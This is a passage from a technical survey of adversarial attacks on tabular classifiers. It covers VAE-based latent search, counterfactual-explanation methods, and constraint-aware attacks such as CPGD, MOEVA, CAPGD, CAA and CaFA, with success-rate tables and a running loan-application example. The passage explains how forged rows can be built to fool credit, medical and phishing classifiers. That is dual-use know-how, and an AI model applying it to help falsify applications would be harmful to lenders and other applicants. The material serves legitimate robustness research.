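The attack starts with one column and adds another only when necessary. It uses the embedding to compute gradients and distances but makes every change in the original columns, so it needs no decoder. Without reconstruction error, the unselected columns keep their exact values. In 2025, researchers designed VAE-based attacks to change fewer columns.

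Mathov and colleagues encode categories as consecutive integers, and the order is arbitrary but still affects which switches the attack can make easily. After scaling, salaried, self-employed and unemployed might be 0, 0.5 and 1. If step 5 picks the nearest legal value, adding 0.2 to a salaried applicant's value has no effect, adding 0.3 turns salaried into self-employed, and reaching unemployed takes more than 0.75. The embedding can learn that salaried and unemployed applicants behave alike, but the attack still changes the numbered column.

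### The consistency condition in practice

The attack does not enforce the consistency condition as defined. Estimating P(X = x* | y) for a whole row is difficult, and Mathov and colleagues suggest several models that could approximate it, including CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, as well as Bayesian networks and decision trees. Searching for a row that both satisfies such a condition and fools the classifier is also hard, with no guarantee that the search will succeed. They therefore solve an easier problem, in which step 5 ensures only that

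P(Xᵢ = xᵢ*) > 0 for each column i

This is much weaker because it checks each column separately, ignores the label and uses a threshold of zero. Mathov and colleagues acknowledge that a row can pass even if the whole row has zero probability. The loan row with an average transaction of 180 and a maximum of 100 passes, since some applicants have an average of 180 and others have a maximum of 100. The rules they list for their datasets also apply to single columns, such as whether a value must be an integer, be positive or belong to a fixed set of categories.

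Mathov and colleagues removed some of the strongest relationships between columns during data preparation, before the attack began. When several columns had correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95, they kept one at random and dropped the others. In a real system, those columns would help catch a forged row, because changing one without the others would break an almost exact relationship. They leave it to future work to preserve correlations better and to find ways to measure whether an attack preserves them. Later gradient and search attacks take explicit cross-column rules as an input.

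### Results on the surrogate

They attacked 500 rows from each of three datasets. Home Credit contains loan requests, and the task is to predict whether the customer will repay. For the intensive care data, the task is to predict whether the patient will die. For the Airbnb data, it is to predict the price of rental listings in large US cities.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Immutable columns | Success on surrogate | Average columns changed | Categorical columns among them |
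|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | just over 300,000 | 52 | 22 | 98.2% | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Intensive care | about 91,000 | 126 | 81 | 94.4% | 3.51 | 1.80 |
| Airbnb | about 57,000 | 157 | 48 | 99.8% | 5.28 | 4.33 |

The Airbnb task is to predict the logarithm of a price instead of a class label, so an attack succeeds when the prediction is wrong by more than 0.75. If this is a natural logarithm, the predicted price is off by a factor of more than two.

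The attack almost always succeeded, usually by changing only one or two columns. Freezing nearly two-thirds of the columns in the intensive care data did not prevent it from succeeding. Limiting an attacker to a few columns and legal values is therefore not enough to protect classifiers for mixed-type data.

Most of the changed columns on Home Credit and Airbnb were categorical, as were about half of those in the intensive care data. Categorical columns suit an attack designed to change few columns, because switching one category can have a large effect on the prediction and counts as one change. But the switch can also change the true label, as when an applicant becomes unemployed, and the success rates do not measure how often this happened.

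### Transfer to tree models

The surrogate is the attacker's own model, so these success rates do not measure how well the attack works on the model a bank would use. For tables, that model is often built from decision trees, which sort a row through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and a gradient boosting machine (GBM) builds trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. A tree's output stays constant until a value crosses a threshold and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient.

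Mathov and colleagues submitted the samples made on the surrogate to all three kinds of model. They also tried selecting columns by their importance to the target, measured by how much each column helps the target's trees separate the labels. The table shows the share of samples that fooled each target, with results for this selection method in brackets.

| Dataset | GBM | Random forest | Single decision tree |
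|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 38.3% (44.3%) | 35.9% (42.2%) | 38.2% (47.5%) |
| Intensive care | 27.0% (36.3%) | 20.4% (36.3%) | 23.6% (60.5%) |
| Airbnb | 14.4% (29.8%) | 18.8% (32.9%) | 21.4% (31.5%) |

Mathov and colleagues call the unadjusted rates high, but they are far below the 94% to 99.8% on the surrogate. On Home Credit, the surrogate's AUC was 0.73 and the GBM's was 0.75, so two models can evidently be about equally accurate and still have different weak points. The adjusted attack did better in every case, but it requires the target's feature importances, which an attacker who can only submit rows and read the outputs does not have.

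According to the preprint's abstract, models trained on such data are "still equally susceptible to adversarial examples". The journal version dropped "equally" from that sentence, but its abstract still argues elsewhere that these models are as susceptible as those trained on images. The experiments include no image classifier, so they support only the weaker claim that the models are susceptible.

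### Which label should the test use?

The consistency condition compares x* with real rows that have the true label y. It is meant to preserve the true label and make the row look ordinary, but it does not fully ensure either.

Suppose 8% of applicants default, and an altered row belongs to someone who will default. Rows like it occur for 4 in 10,000 defaulters and 2 in 10,000 people who repay. With a threshold of 3 in 10,000, the row meets the condition. But among 100,000 applicants, about 3 defaulters and 18 people who repay would have such a row, so the most probable true label is "will repay", and a classifier that predicts repayment is making the best possible guess. Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold sample avoids this mistake because it uses the label that is most probable given the row.

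A system that screens for suspicious rows does not know the true label either. If it did, there would be no need for a classifier. It can only ask whether a row is unusual among all applications, which depends on

p(x*) = Σ p(x* | y′) · p(y′), summed over every label y′

A row that meets the consistency condition has p(x*) of at least c · p(y). For a defaulter, this lower bound is only 8% of the threshold, so the condition guarantees little when y is rare. It can also reject rows that are rare among defaulters but so common among people who repay that they would pass the screening easily. A dishonest applicant would most like to imitate these rows.

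Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, used the opposite label. They considered a malicious file that an attacker wants to pass off as legitimate, and added a density term to the attack:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k( (x − xᵢ)/h ), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The function ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the maliciousness score the classifier gives x, and x⁰ is the original file. The sum runs over n samples xᵢ that the classifier labels legitimate. Each adds a bump k of width h centred on itself, so the sum is large where these samples are dense.

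Their first concern was getting past the classifier. A gradient attack can reach a region with almost no training data, where the classifier's output is unreliable and the attacker cannot be confident that her estimate holds for the real target. Staying near legitimate samples reduces that risk, but the attacker may need to change more of the file to reach the same score.

The correct label for an altered row depends on whether changing its columns can change the true class. A payment made with a stolen card remains fraudulent whatever amount or time the thief chooses. The thief has no reason to make it resemble other fraud, so it makes sense to compare it with legitimate payments, as Biggio and colleagues propose. A loan applicant's label, however, depends partly on the facts in her row. If her income and savings really change until she resembles people who repay, she may well repay too,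 and the bank makes no error by approving her. If she only writes down a false income, her finances and true label don't change. The same altered row can therefore be an adversarial sample or one the bank correctly approves, depending on whether its new values are true.

Some researchers would drop the requirement that an altered row keep its true label. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues argue that a feasible row is a threat whenever the attacker gets what she wants, even if the row's true label has changed. This definition suits a security team that counts losses, but it doesn't distinguish a classifier's error from a correct response to new facts.

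Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and counted six that considered whether an altered row keeps its true label, eleven that considered whether it looks plausible, and none that considered both. They place Mathov and colleagues in the first group and LowProFool in the second.

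## 2019–2022: latent search for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed a classifier's decision by giving a similar row that the classifier labels differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly in response to European data protection law. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her it would have approved the loan at £45,000.

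They find the altered row x′ by solving

minimise ( f(x′) − s )² + λ · d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the classifier's score, s is the score needed for approval, d is a distance and λ is its weight. An attacker who wants the bank to approve her application could minimise the same expression. But researchers on counterfactuals work mostly with tables, while most research on attacks concerns images. They therefore needed generative models that could handle mixed-type data, and some of them chose a VAE called HI-VAE.

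### A distribution for each type of column

Standard VAEs use one kind of output distribution for every input, which suits pixels. Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues (2018), in *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs*, gave each column a distribution that matches its type. The HI-VAE decoder returns the parameters of these distributions:

| Column type | Distribution | Decoder returns | Example |
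|---|---|---|---|
| Any real number | Gaussian | mean and variance | account balance |
| Positive number | log-normal | mean and variance of the logarithm | income |
| Count | Poisson | expected count | number of open loans |
| Category | categorical | a raw score for each category | employment type |
| Ordered category | ordinal logit | a position and a set of thresholds | education level |

With a log-normal distribution, income can never be negative, because the decoder predicts its logarithm (about 10.86 for an income of 52,000). The Poisson distribution gives a count of k the probability

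P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the expected count. An applicant can't have 1.6 open loans, but if the decoder returns an expected count of 1.6, the most probable count is 1. For a category, a softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities.

For ordered categories, the decoder places the row at a position h on a line that thresholds θᵣ divide into levels. The probability of being at level r or below is

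P(x ≤ r) = 1 / (1 + exp(h − θᵣ))

If the levels are school, degree and postgraduate, the thresholds are −1 and 1, and h is 0.5, the probabilities are about 18%, 44% and 38%. Increasing h shifts probability towards the higher levels, so the model preserves their order, which one-hot encoding discards.

Taking the most probable value from each distribution always gives a value of the right type. Relations between columns still have no such guarantee, because the decoder multiplies the columns' probabilities together:

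p(x|z) = p(x₁|z) · p(x₂|z) · … · p(x_D|z)

Once the code z is fixed, the columns are independent. They are related only through the code and the network layer that processes it.

Nazabal and colleagues tested how well HI-VAE captures relations between columns by deleting 20% of the values in each dataset and having the model fill them in. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, its error on numeric columns was 10.6% of a column's range, compared with 11.1% for filling in the column's average and 8.3% for an earlier latent-feature model. On a credit-default dataset, its error was 4.3%, compared with 5.6% for the average and 3.5% for a method that predicts each column from the others by regression. When categorical columns were included, HI-VAE was the only method that beat filling in averages on all six datasets, but it clearly failed to capture some of the relations between numeric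 columns.

### REVISE: following the gradient

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, searched the latent space of a HI-VAE for counterfactuals. Their algorithm, REVISE, encodes the row and then takes gradient steps on the code z to

minimise ℓ( f(G(z)), 1 ) + λ · c(x, G(z))

where G is the decoder, ℓ is the classifier's loss for the desired label 1, and c is a distance between rows. It stops when the label changes. This is nearly the same as the attack by Stutz and colleagues, except that REVISE penalises distance in the columns instead of limiting the latent perturbation. It needs a differentiable classifier, so it does not work directly on decision trees.

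Joshi and colleagues applied REVISE to credit card clients whom a classifier expected to default. For one client and a neural network classifier, it suggested these changes, among others:

| Column | Original | Suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum bill over the last six months | 2,240 | 1,549 |
| Most recent bill | 2,050 | 2,060 |
| Months with high spending in the last six | 6 | 1.91 |
| Total overdue counts | 1 | 0.51 |
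| Total months overdue | 12 | 0.4 |

The most recent bill is higher than the supposed maximum, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this contradiction. They propose optimising the columns directly under explicit constraints, with a penalty for distance from the manifold.

The count of 0.51 instead arose because Joshi and colleagues set the HI-VAE to model this column as a positive real number, which allows fractions. Type-specific distributions therefore help only if the user assigns the right types.

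REVISE also changed a median of nine columns, while an existing method for linear classifiers changed two. Joshi and colleagues considered the existing method's suggestions unrealistic because its few changes were very large. For the client in the table, that method raised the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010.

Their results also suggest that reconstruction error was large. When they varied λ from 0.00001 to 10 with a linear classifier, the average latent distance rose about seventyfold, from 0.0067 to 0.477, but the average distance between the original and suggested rows stayed at about 3,607. If the search had caused most of that distance, the distance should have changed as the search moved further in the latent space. Decoding the original row's latent code, without any search, probably already produced a row about that far away.

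### C-CHVAE: keeping some columns fixed

A free latent search can change any column, including ones the applicant cannot change. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, addressed this with C-CHVAE. They split a row into free columns x_f and protected columns x_p, and adapted HI-VAE to model p(x_f | x_p), the distribution of the free columns given the protected ones. The search then solves

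minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f( G(z + δ), x_p ) ≠ f( x_f, x_p )

Here z is the row's code, which the encoder computes from both the free and the protected columns. The decoder G produces only the free columns, and the protected ones keep their original values.

The difference might look like this for the loan applicant, with invented results:

| Column | Original | Free latent search | Search with age protected |
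|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 41 | 36 | 41 |
| Income | 52,000 | 58,000 | 61,000 |
| Average transaction | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| Maximum transaction | 200 | 240 | 230 |
| Employment type | salaried | salaried | salaried |

In the free search, the decoder outputs age, which changes with the code. When age is protected, the decoder doesn't output it, so it stays at 41 however far the code moves. This strictly enforces the rule on immutable features that Mathov and colleagues call feasibility.

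If an attacker instead ran the free search and changed the age back to 41 afterwards, the other values would still come from a row the decoder built for a 36-year-old, and restoring the age might also restore the original label. C-CHVAE avoids both problems by submitting every candidate to the classifier with the true age in place and by learning which incomes and jobs are common among people of that age. It still only encourages a match between age and the other columns, without guaranteeing one, and the free columns still have reconstruction error.

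C-CHVAE finds δ with a random search like that of Zhao and colleagues. It samples codes at growing distances from z, keeps the closest one that changes the label, and stops searching if the codes leave the range seen in training. Both searches work on any classifier, including tree models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested C-CHVAE on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, which contains applications for home equity credit. Its counterfactuals were outliers less often than those of three other methods, by up to 20 percentage points on Give Me Some Credit. They were also better connected to real rows that the classifier had correctly given the desired label.

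Counterfactuals found by latent search had the disadvantage of being harder for a person to achieve. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured difficulty in percentiles, so raising an applicant's income from the 40th to the 60th percentile counts as 20 points. An attacker can report a higher income without earning it, so the difficulty matters less to them unless the bank checks.

The method also holds fixed only the columns the user lists. For Give Me Some Credit, these were age and number of dependents. The method could still change the number of times a borrower had paid at least 90 days late, although borrowers cannot undo past late payments.

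*TABCF* (2024), which introduced a transformer-based VAE for tabular counterfactuals, still used REVISE and C-CHVAE as baselines. An attack from 2025 was also built on a VAE for mixed-type inputs.

### How similar are the results?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared counterfactual methods with attacks, both mathematically and on real data. They first considered methods that change the columns directly, and assumed that the classifier's score is linear near the row:

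f(x) = w · x + b

The shortest route to the decision boundary, where the score is 0, then follows the weights w:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

DeepFool, an image attack, takes exactly this step and repeats it if the classifier is not linear. The method by Wachter and colleagues and the attack by Carlini and Wagner also move along w, but their settings determine how far. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that all three methods produce the same row with suitable settings and a target score of 0.

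Suppose the loan applicant scores −0.5 and the bank refuses her, and the only nonzero weights are 4 for scaled income and −3 for scaled average transaction. Then ‖w‖² is 25, and the change δ is 0.08 in scaled income and −0.06 in scaled average transaction. Her income rises to 68,000 and her average transaction falls to 20. The bank could offer the changed row as an explanation, and an attacker could submit it as a false application.

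A comparison of C-CHVAE with the latent search method of Zhao and colleagues found that their objectives are identical if C-CHVAE has no protected columns and both methods use the same encoder and decoder. This mostly restates how the methods are defined, since both then look for the smallest latent change that alters the label. The result also excludes protected columns, the main feature that C-CHVAE added for tables.

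The two searches use random samples, so they can still return different rows. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that

‖x_C − x_N‖ ≤ L · (r_C + r_N)

where x_C and x_N are the two results, r_C and r_N are the latent distances at which the searches succeeded, and L is the most the decoder can stretch a distance. If L is 2 and the searches succeeded at 0.3 and 0.4, the rows are at most 1.4 apart. The bound follows because each result is within L times its search distance of the same decoded starting row. It would hold even if the searches went in opposite directions, so it shows similarity only when both succeed close to the start.

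The experiments used Adult, German Credit (1,000 credit applications) and COMPAS (10,000 criminal defendants). Every measured distance between a counterfactual and its matching adversarial sample was within its bound. The researchers also ranked the columns by how much each method changed them and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The averages for a neural network classifier were:

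| Attack | Wachter et al., COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Wachter et al., Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Zhao et al. | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Whether a method searched the columns or the latent space mattered more than whether it was designed to explain or to attack. However, the near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and the method of Zhao and colleagues is unsurprising, because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both the same encoder and decoder and let every column change. They also trained these networks with squared error on one-hot data, without HI-VAE's type-specific distributions.

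Rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes, so they separately counted two rows as a match when the L2 distance between them, divided by the square root of the number of inputs, was below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. This test is loose for a short row. The encoded loan row has seven numbers, and two results that differ by 10,000 in income would match even at the 0.02 threshold.

### Do counterfactuals and adversarial samples differ?

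Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but saw two differences. Attacks tend to spread small changes over many inputs, whereas a useful counterfactual explanation changes only a few. Attacks on images also produce pictures that could not occur naturally.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Some attacks change only one pixel, and some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically equivalent and differ only in what the inputs mean. A person can learn something about a decision from a change in income but not from a change in one pixel.

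In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. It still has counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a given 3, but it has no adversarial samples, because those must be misclassified. The two concepts therefore differ, since a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly.

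Freiesleben also describes an applicant who could get a loan by earning 5,000 euros more and having one fewer loan, or by claiming two pets she doesn't own. The first option is a counterfactual explanation she can act on, while the second deceives the bank because her circumstances haven't changed.

He adds that, as a smaller difference, a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an attack can succeed from further away. This matters because if a suggested row unnecessarily changes an applicant's gender, she may wrongly conclude that gender was a reason for the refusal. C-CHVAE does not always meet this standard, because it picks the closest of a random set of codes, and a closer one may exist outside that set.

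Freiesleben argues that purpose alone does not separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, because a person can use an explanation to cheat and an attacker may want a realistic row. Pawelczyk and colleagues had argued in their C-CHVAE paper that counterfactuals do not fool a classifier in the usual sense because people have to make real changes to achieve them, but this distinction depends on how someone uses the row rather than on the row itself.

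Adversarial samples and counterfactual explanations are defined differently, as Freiesleben argues, but the search for them is the same, as Browne and Swift argue. The definition of an adversarial sample refers to the true label, but the objectives of REVISE and C-CHVAE do not. Either algorithm can therefore be used as an attack, but its success rate will include rows that the classifier labels correctly.

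Separating those rows from real errors is especially hard in lending. Browne and Swift point out that a loan decision has no independent ground truth, unlike a prediction about what an image shows. An applicant the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay, so nobody observes whether the refusal was a mistake.

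## 2021–2025: gradient and search attacks that obey constraints

Joshi and colleagues proposed explicit constraints to fix the contradictory rows that REVISE produces. Since 2021, researchers at the University of Luxembourg have developed attacks that use such constraints, and these are the standard a VAE attack has to meet. FGSM and PGD are weak comparisons because they ignore all of the table's constraints, so even a poor attack can easily produce more valid rows than PGD.

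*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) presents two attacks, CPGD and MOEVA, that use the same user-supplied list of rules that every real row of a dataset satisfies. The rules can contain arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or", so they can cover relations between columns as well as each column's permitted range.

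### From rules to penalties

Both attacks need to know how far a row is from obeying a rule, so they turn each rule into a penalty. The rule that the average transaction must not exceed the maximum becomes

penalty = max(0, average − maximum)

The loan applicant's original values of 80 and 200 give a penalty of 0. If an attack raises her average to 230, the penalty is 30. Simonetto and colleagues scale every column to between 0 and 1, and on the loan row's scale the same violation comes to 0.03. Other rules translate as follows:

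| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ a tiny positive number |
| a = b | absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several listed values | distance from a to the nearest of them |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of the two penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | smaller of the two penalties |

The last line also covers if-then rules. For example, the rule that a web address containing "http" must contain a slash means that the address has either no "http" or at least one slash. The penalties for all the rules add up to zero only when the row obeys every rule.

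### CPGD: penalties inside the loss

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise. It looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise J(x + δ, y) − Σᵢ penaltyᵢ(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Move the columns the attacker can change in the direction that raises this combined objective.
2. Repair any rule whose penalty is non-convex, meaning that following its slope downhill may lead to a dead end.
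3. Move the row back inside the distance budget.

If the applicant's average transaction has risen above her maximum, the penalty grows by 1 for each additional unit. If the classifier's loss grows by only 0.4 per unit, the combined slope is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the next step lowers the average. If the loss grows by 3 per unit, the combined slope is 2, and the average keeps rising. CPGD therefore pushes rows toward satisfying the constraints but does not guarantee that they will.

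Simonetto and colleagues tested CPGD on neural networks for two datasets. LCLD contains loans from Lending Club, with 19 immutable features and 10 rules that relate columns. CTU-13 contains normal and botnet network traffic, with 324 immutable features and 360 such rules. The table shows the percentage of rows for which each attack met the rules, fooled the classifier, or did both. One version of PGD passes its result to a mathematical solver that looks for a nearby row that obeys the rules.

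| Attack | LCLD: rules | LCLD: fooled | LCLD: both | CTU-13: rules | CTU-13: fooled | CTU-13: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CPGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

PGD fooled the botnet classifier every time, but none of the rows it produced described traffic that could exist. The solver made all of those rows valid, after which they no longer fooled the classifier. CPGD did a little better on loans but failed on CTU-13, the botnet dataset, because, according to Simonetto and colleagues, the 360 constraint penalties pulled the gradient in conflicting directions.

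### MOEVA: evolution instead of gradients

MOEVA (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack) uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate rows over many generations. It tries to minimise three quantities: the probability the classifier gives the true class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty. The procedure is:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original row, which already obeys every rule.
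2. Create new rows by taking some columns from one parent and the rest from another.
3. Randomly change some values in the new rows, keeping immutable features fixed and every column within its range.
4. Score all the rows on the three quantities and keep the best, then return to step 2.

The algorithm compares rows on all three scores using dominance. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose row A has a true-class probability of 0.30, a distance of 0.20 and no penalty, and row B scores 0.10, 0.30 and 0.03. Neither dominates the other, so both tend to survive. A third row with scores of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.01 is worse than A on all three, so the algorithm drops it first.

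This avoids weighing loss against penalty, which caused CPGD to fail. MOEVA can keep valid rows that don't yet fool the classifier alongside invalid rows that do, and combine their columns later. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on random forests, where it succeeded on 41.51% of loans, 39.30% of malware files, 31.89% of phishing addresses and 5.41% of botnet rows.

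The drawback is that MOEVA needs many queries. With the settings the Luxembourg group used in 2024 (100 generations of 100 new rows each), it submits about 10,000 candidates to the classifier for every row it attacks.

### CAPGD: adaptive steps and repair

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that CPGD's search method caused its poor results, since its step size shrank on a fixed schedule regardless of the attack's progress. Their replacement, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), keeps the penalties and changes four other things.

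CAPGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved and the previous checkpoint left the step unchanged.

CAPGD also has momentum, which carries part of each move over to the next:

xₖ₊₁ = R( Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ) )

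Here z is the point an ordinary gradient step would reach, Π is the projection onto the budget, and R is a repair operator. If an ordinary step would raise the applicant's scaled income by 0.04 and the previous iteration raised it by 0.08, CAPGD raises it by 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

The repair operator deals with rules in which one column is a formula of the others. In LCLD, for example, the loan amount L, the interest rate R per period and the number of payments T determine the instalment:

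instalment = L · R · (1 + R)ᵀ / ( (1 + R)ᵀ − 1 )

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. If the attack cuts the loan to 9,000, CAPGD's repair operator changes the instalment to 298.93. A gradient step alone would almost never produce the exact value that the equality requires. CPGD's repair function covered only non-convex rules. CAPGD also runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget.

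On phishing addresses, the TabTransformer network correctly classified 93.6% of the attacked class before any attack, 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Across all the datasets and networks, CAPGD succeeded on every row where CPGD or LowProFool did, and on 6,597 more.

Simonetto and colleagues also removed each component of the attack in turn. Without repair at every iteration, the attack became much weaker on loans, where the robust accuracy of the TabNet network rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. This change made almost no difference on phishing addresses or medical records. Adaptive steps mattered most on medical records, where removing them raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%.

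### CAA: the cheap attack first

Constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every row, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD fails. Its final check accepts a row only if the row obeys all the rules, lies within the distance budget and is misclassified. CAA needs this check because repair comes after projection and can push a row back outside the budget. An invalid row counts as a failed attack, so the robust accuracies below reflect the rules.

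Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on four datasets. LCLD is the loan data, and CTU is the botnet data. URL contains 11,430 legitimate and phishing web addresses, with 14 rules that relate columns. WIDS contains 91,713 intensive care patients, with 30 such rules. The attacks start from examples in the class that matters most to an attacker or a hospital, such as phishing addresses or patients who die. The table gives the least and most robust network on each dataset under CAA, with accuracies in per cent and run times in seconds.

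| Dataset and network | Clean | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
| URL, STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 90 | 73 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 | 10 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 | 57 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 |
| CTU, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 105 | 119 |
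| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |
| WIDS, STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 64 | 59 |

CAA reduced robust accuracy the most, or tied for the most, in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was STG on loans, where BF*, an older search attack, lowered robust accuracy further, to 53.0%. STG held up best or joint best on every dataset. It learns to switch off columns it doesn't need, which may leave an attacker fewer to exploit.

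CAPGD failed completely on CTU, and any successful attacks came from MOEVA. High accuracy under attack can also mean that the search was too short. RLN's accuracy on CTU was 94.0% after 100 generations of MOEVA, but fell below 40% after 200 and to zero after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG stayed robust.

CAA's L2 distance budget of 0.5 also affects how it can change categories. On the loan row's one-hot scale, switching from salaried to self-employed covers a distance of 1.41, so the budget would forbid it.

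### CaFA: learning the rules from data

CAA works only if someone has written down the constraints. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from the training data instead. It distinguishes structure constraints, which concern one column's type and permitted values, from relation constraints between columns. The attack satisfies the structure constraints during a gradient search and the relation constraints afterwards.

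The gradient search, TabPGD, scales each step to the range of the column. With a limit of 1/30 of the range, the loan applicant's income could change by up to 6,667 and her average transaction by up to 33. TabPGD rounds integer columns after every step. For a categorical column, it sums the gradient for each one-hot slot over all iterations so far and picks the slot with the largest total. A category can therefore switch even when the numeric budget is small, which rounding prevents in plain PGD.

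An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of altered columns. It runs TabPGD, scores how much each column's change contributed to the attack, freezes the least useful column at its original value and runs TabPGD again, up to 30 times.

The relation rules are denial constraints, a form that database researchers use to find errors in tables. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows x and x′. Suppose that people with higher average transactions nearly always have higher maximums too. A mining program might then find this rule:

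never both: x.average > x′.average and x.maximum < x′.maximum

CaFA checks an altered row by comparing it with a real training row. To keep rule mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compare each column only with the same column in the other row, so no rule can directly require "average ≤ maximum". For example, if the training row's average and maximum are both 150, the rule for these columns rejects a row with an average of 180 and a maximum of 100, but accepts one with an average of 230 and a maximum of 200, which is also impossible. Each rule may fail for up to 1% of the training data, so that a few odd records don't exclude a useful pattern.

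In the last stage, the Z3 solver adjusts the altered row to satisfy the mined rules. It lets only a few columns change, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules. A binary search finds the smallest number of free columns that allows a solution, up to half of all columns. Changing fewer columns lowers the risk of restoring the correct label, which is how the solver undid PGD's attacks in 2021.

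Projection can still stop a row from fooling the classifier. On a phishing dataset, 94% of the rows from TabPGD with CWL0 fooled a standard neural network, and 47.4% both fooled it and obeyed the mined rules. After projection, the share that fooled the network fell to 63.5%, but the share that did both rose to 58.5%.

### How well CaFA works

Ben-Tov and colleagues used three datasets: the phishing data, a bank's marketing data for predicting which clients would buy a product, and Adult. They dropped 38 columns from the phishing data and five from the bank data, so the three datasets have between 10 and 13 columns each. The table shows the percentage of rows that fooled a standard neural network and obeyed the mined rules.

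| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| CPGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MOEVA | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| CaFA without CWL0 | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| CaFA with CWL0 | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

CaFA with CWL0 also beat MOEVA on TabNet, by 44.1% to 37.3% on phishing, 17.6% to 12.6% on the bank data and 43.7% to 30.7% on Adult. The other attacks received the same mined rules, about 5,000 per dataset, which is a hard test for CPGD, since it had already failed with 360 rules. The ranking might differ with a short list of rules written by an expert.

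The mined rules are also imperfect. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured completeness, the share of real test rows that obey all the rules, and soundness, the share of deliberately broken rows that the rules catch. To break a row, they violated known facts about the bank data, such as that students are single and no older than 35. Three sets of mined rules gave:

| Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
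|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The chosen set of 5,000 rules rejects about one real bank client in nine and accepts a quarter of the impossible ones. The attack's reported success rate also depends on the set, falling from about 78% with a small, lenient one to about 30% with a good one. A feasible success rate therefore means little unless the quality of the rules is also known.

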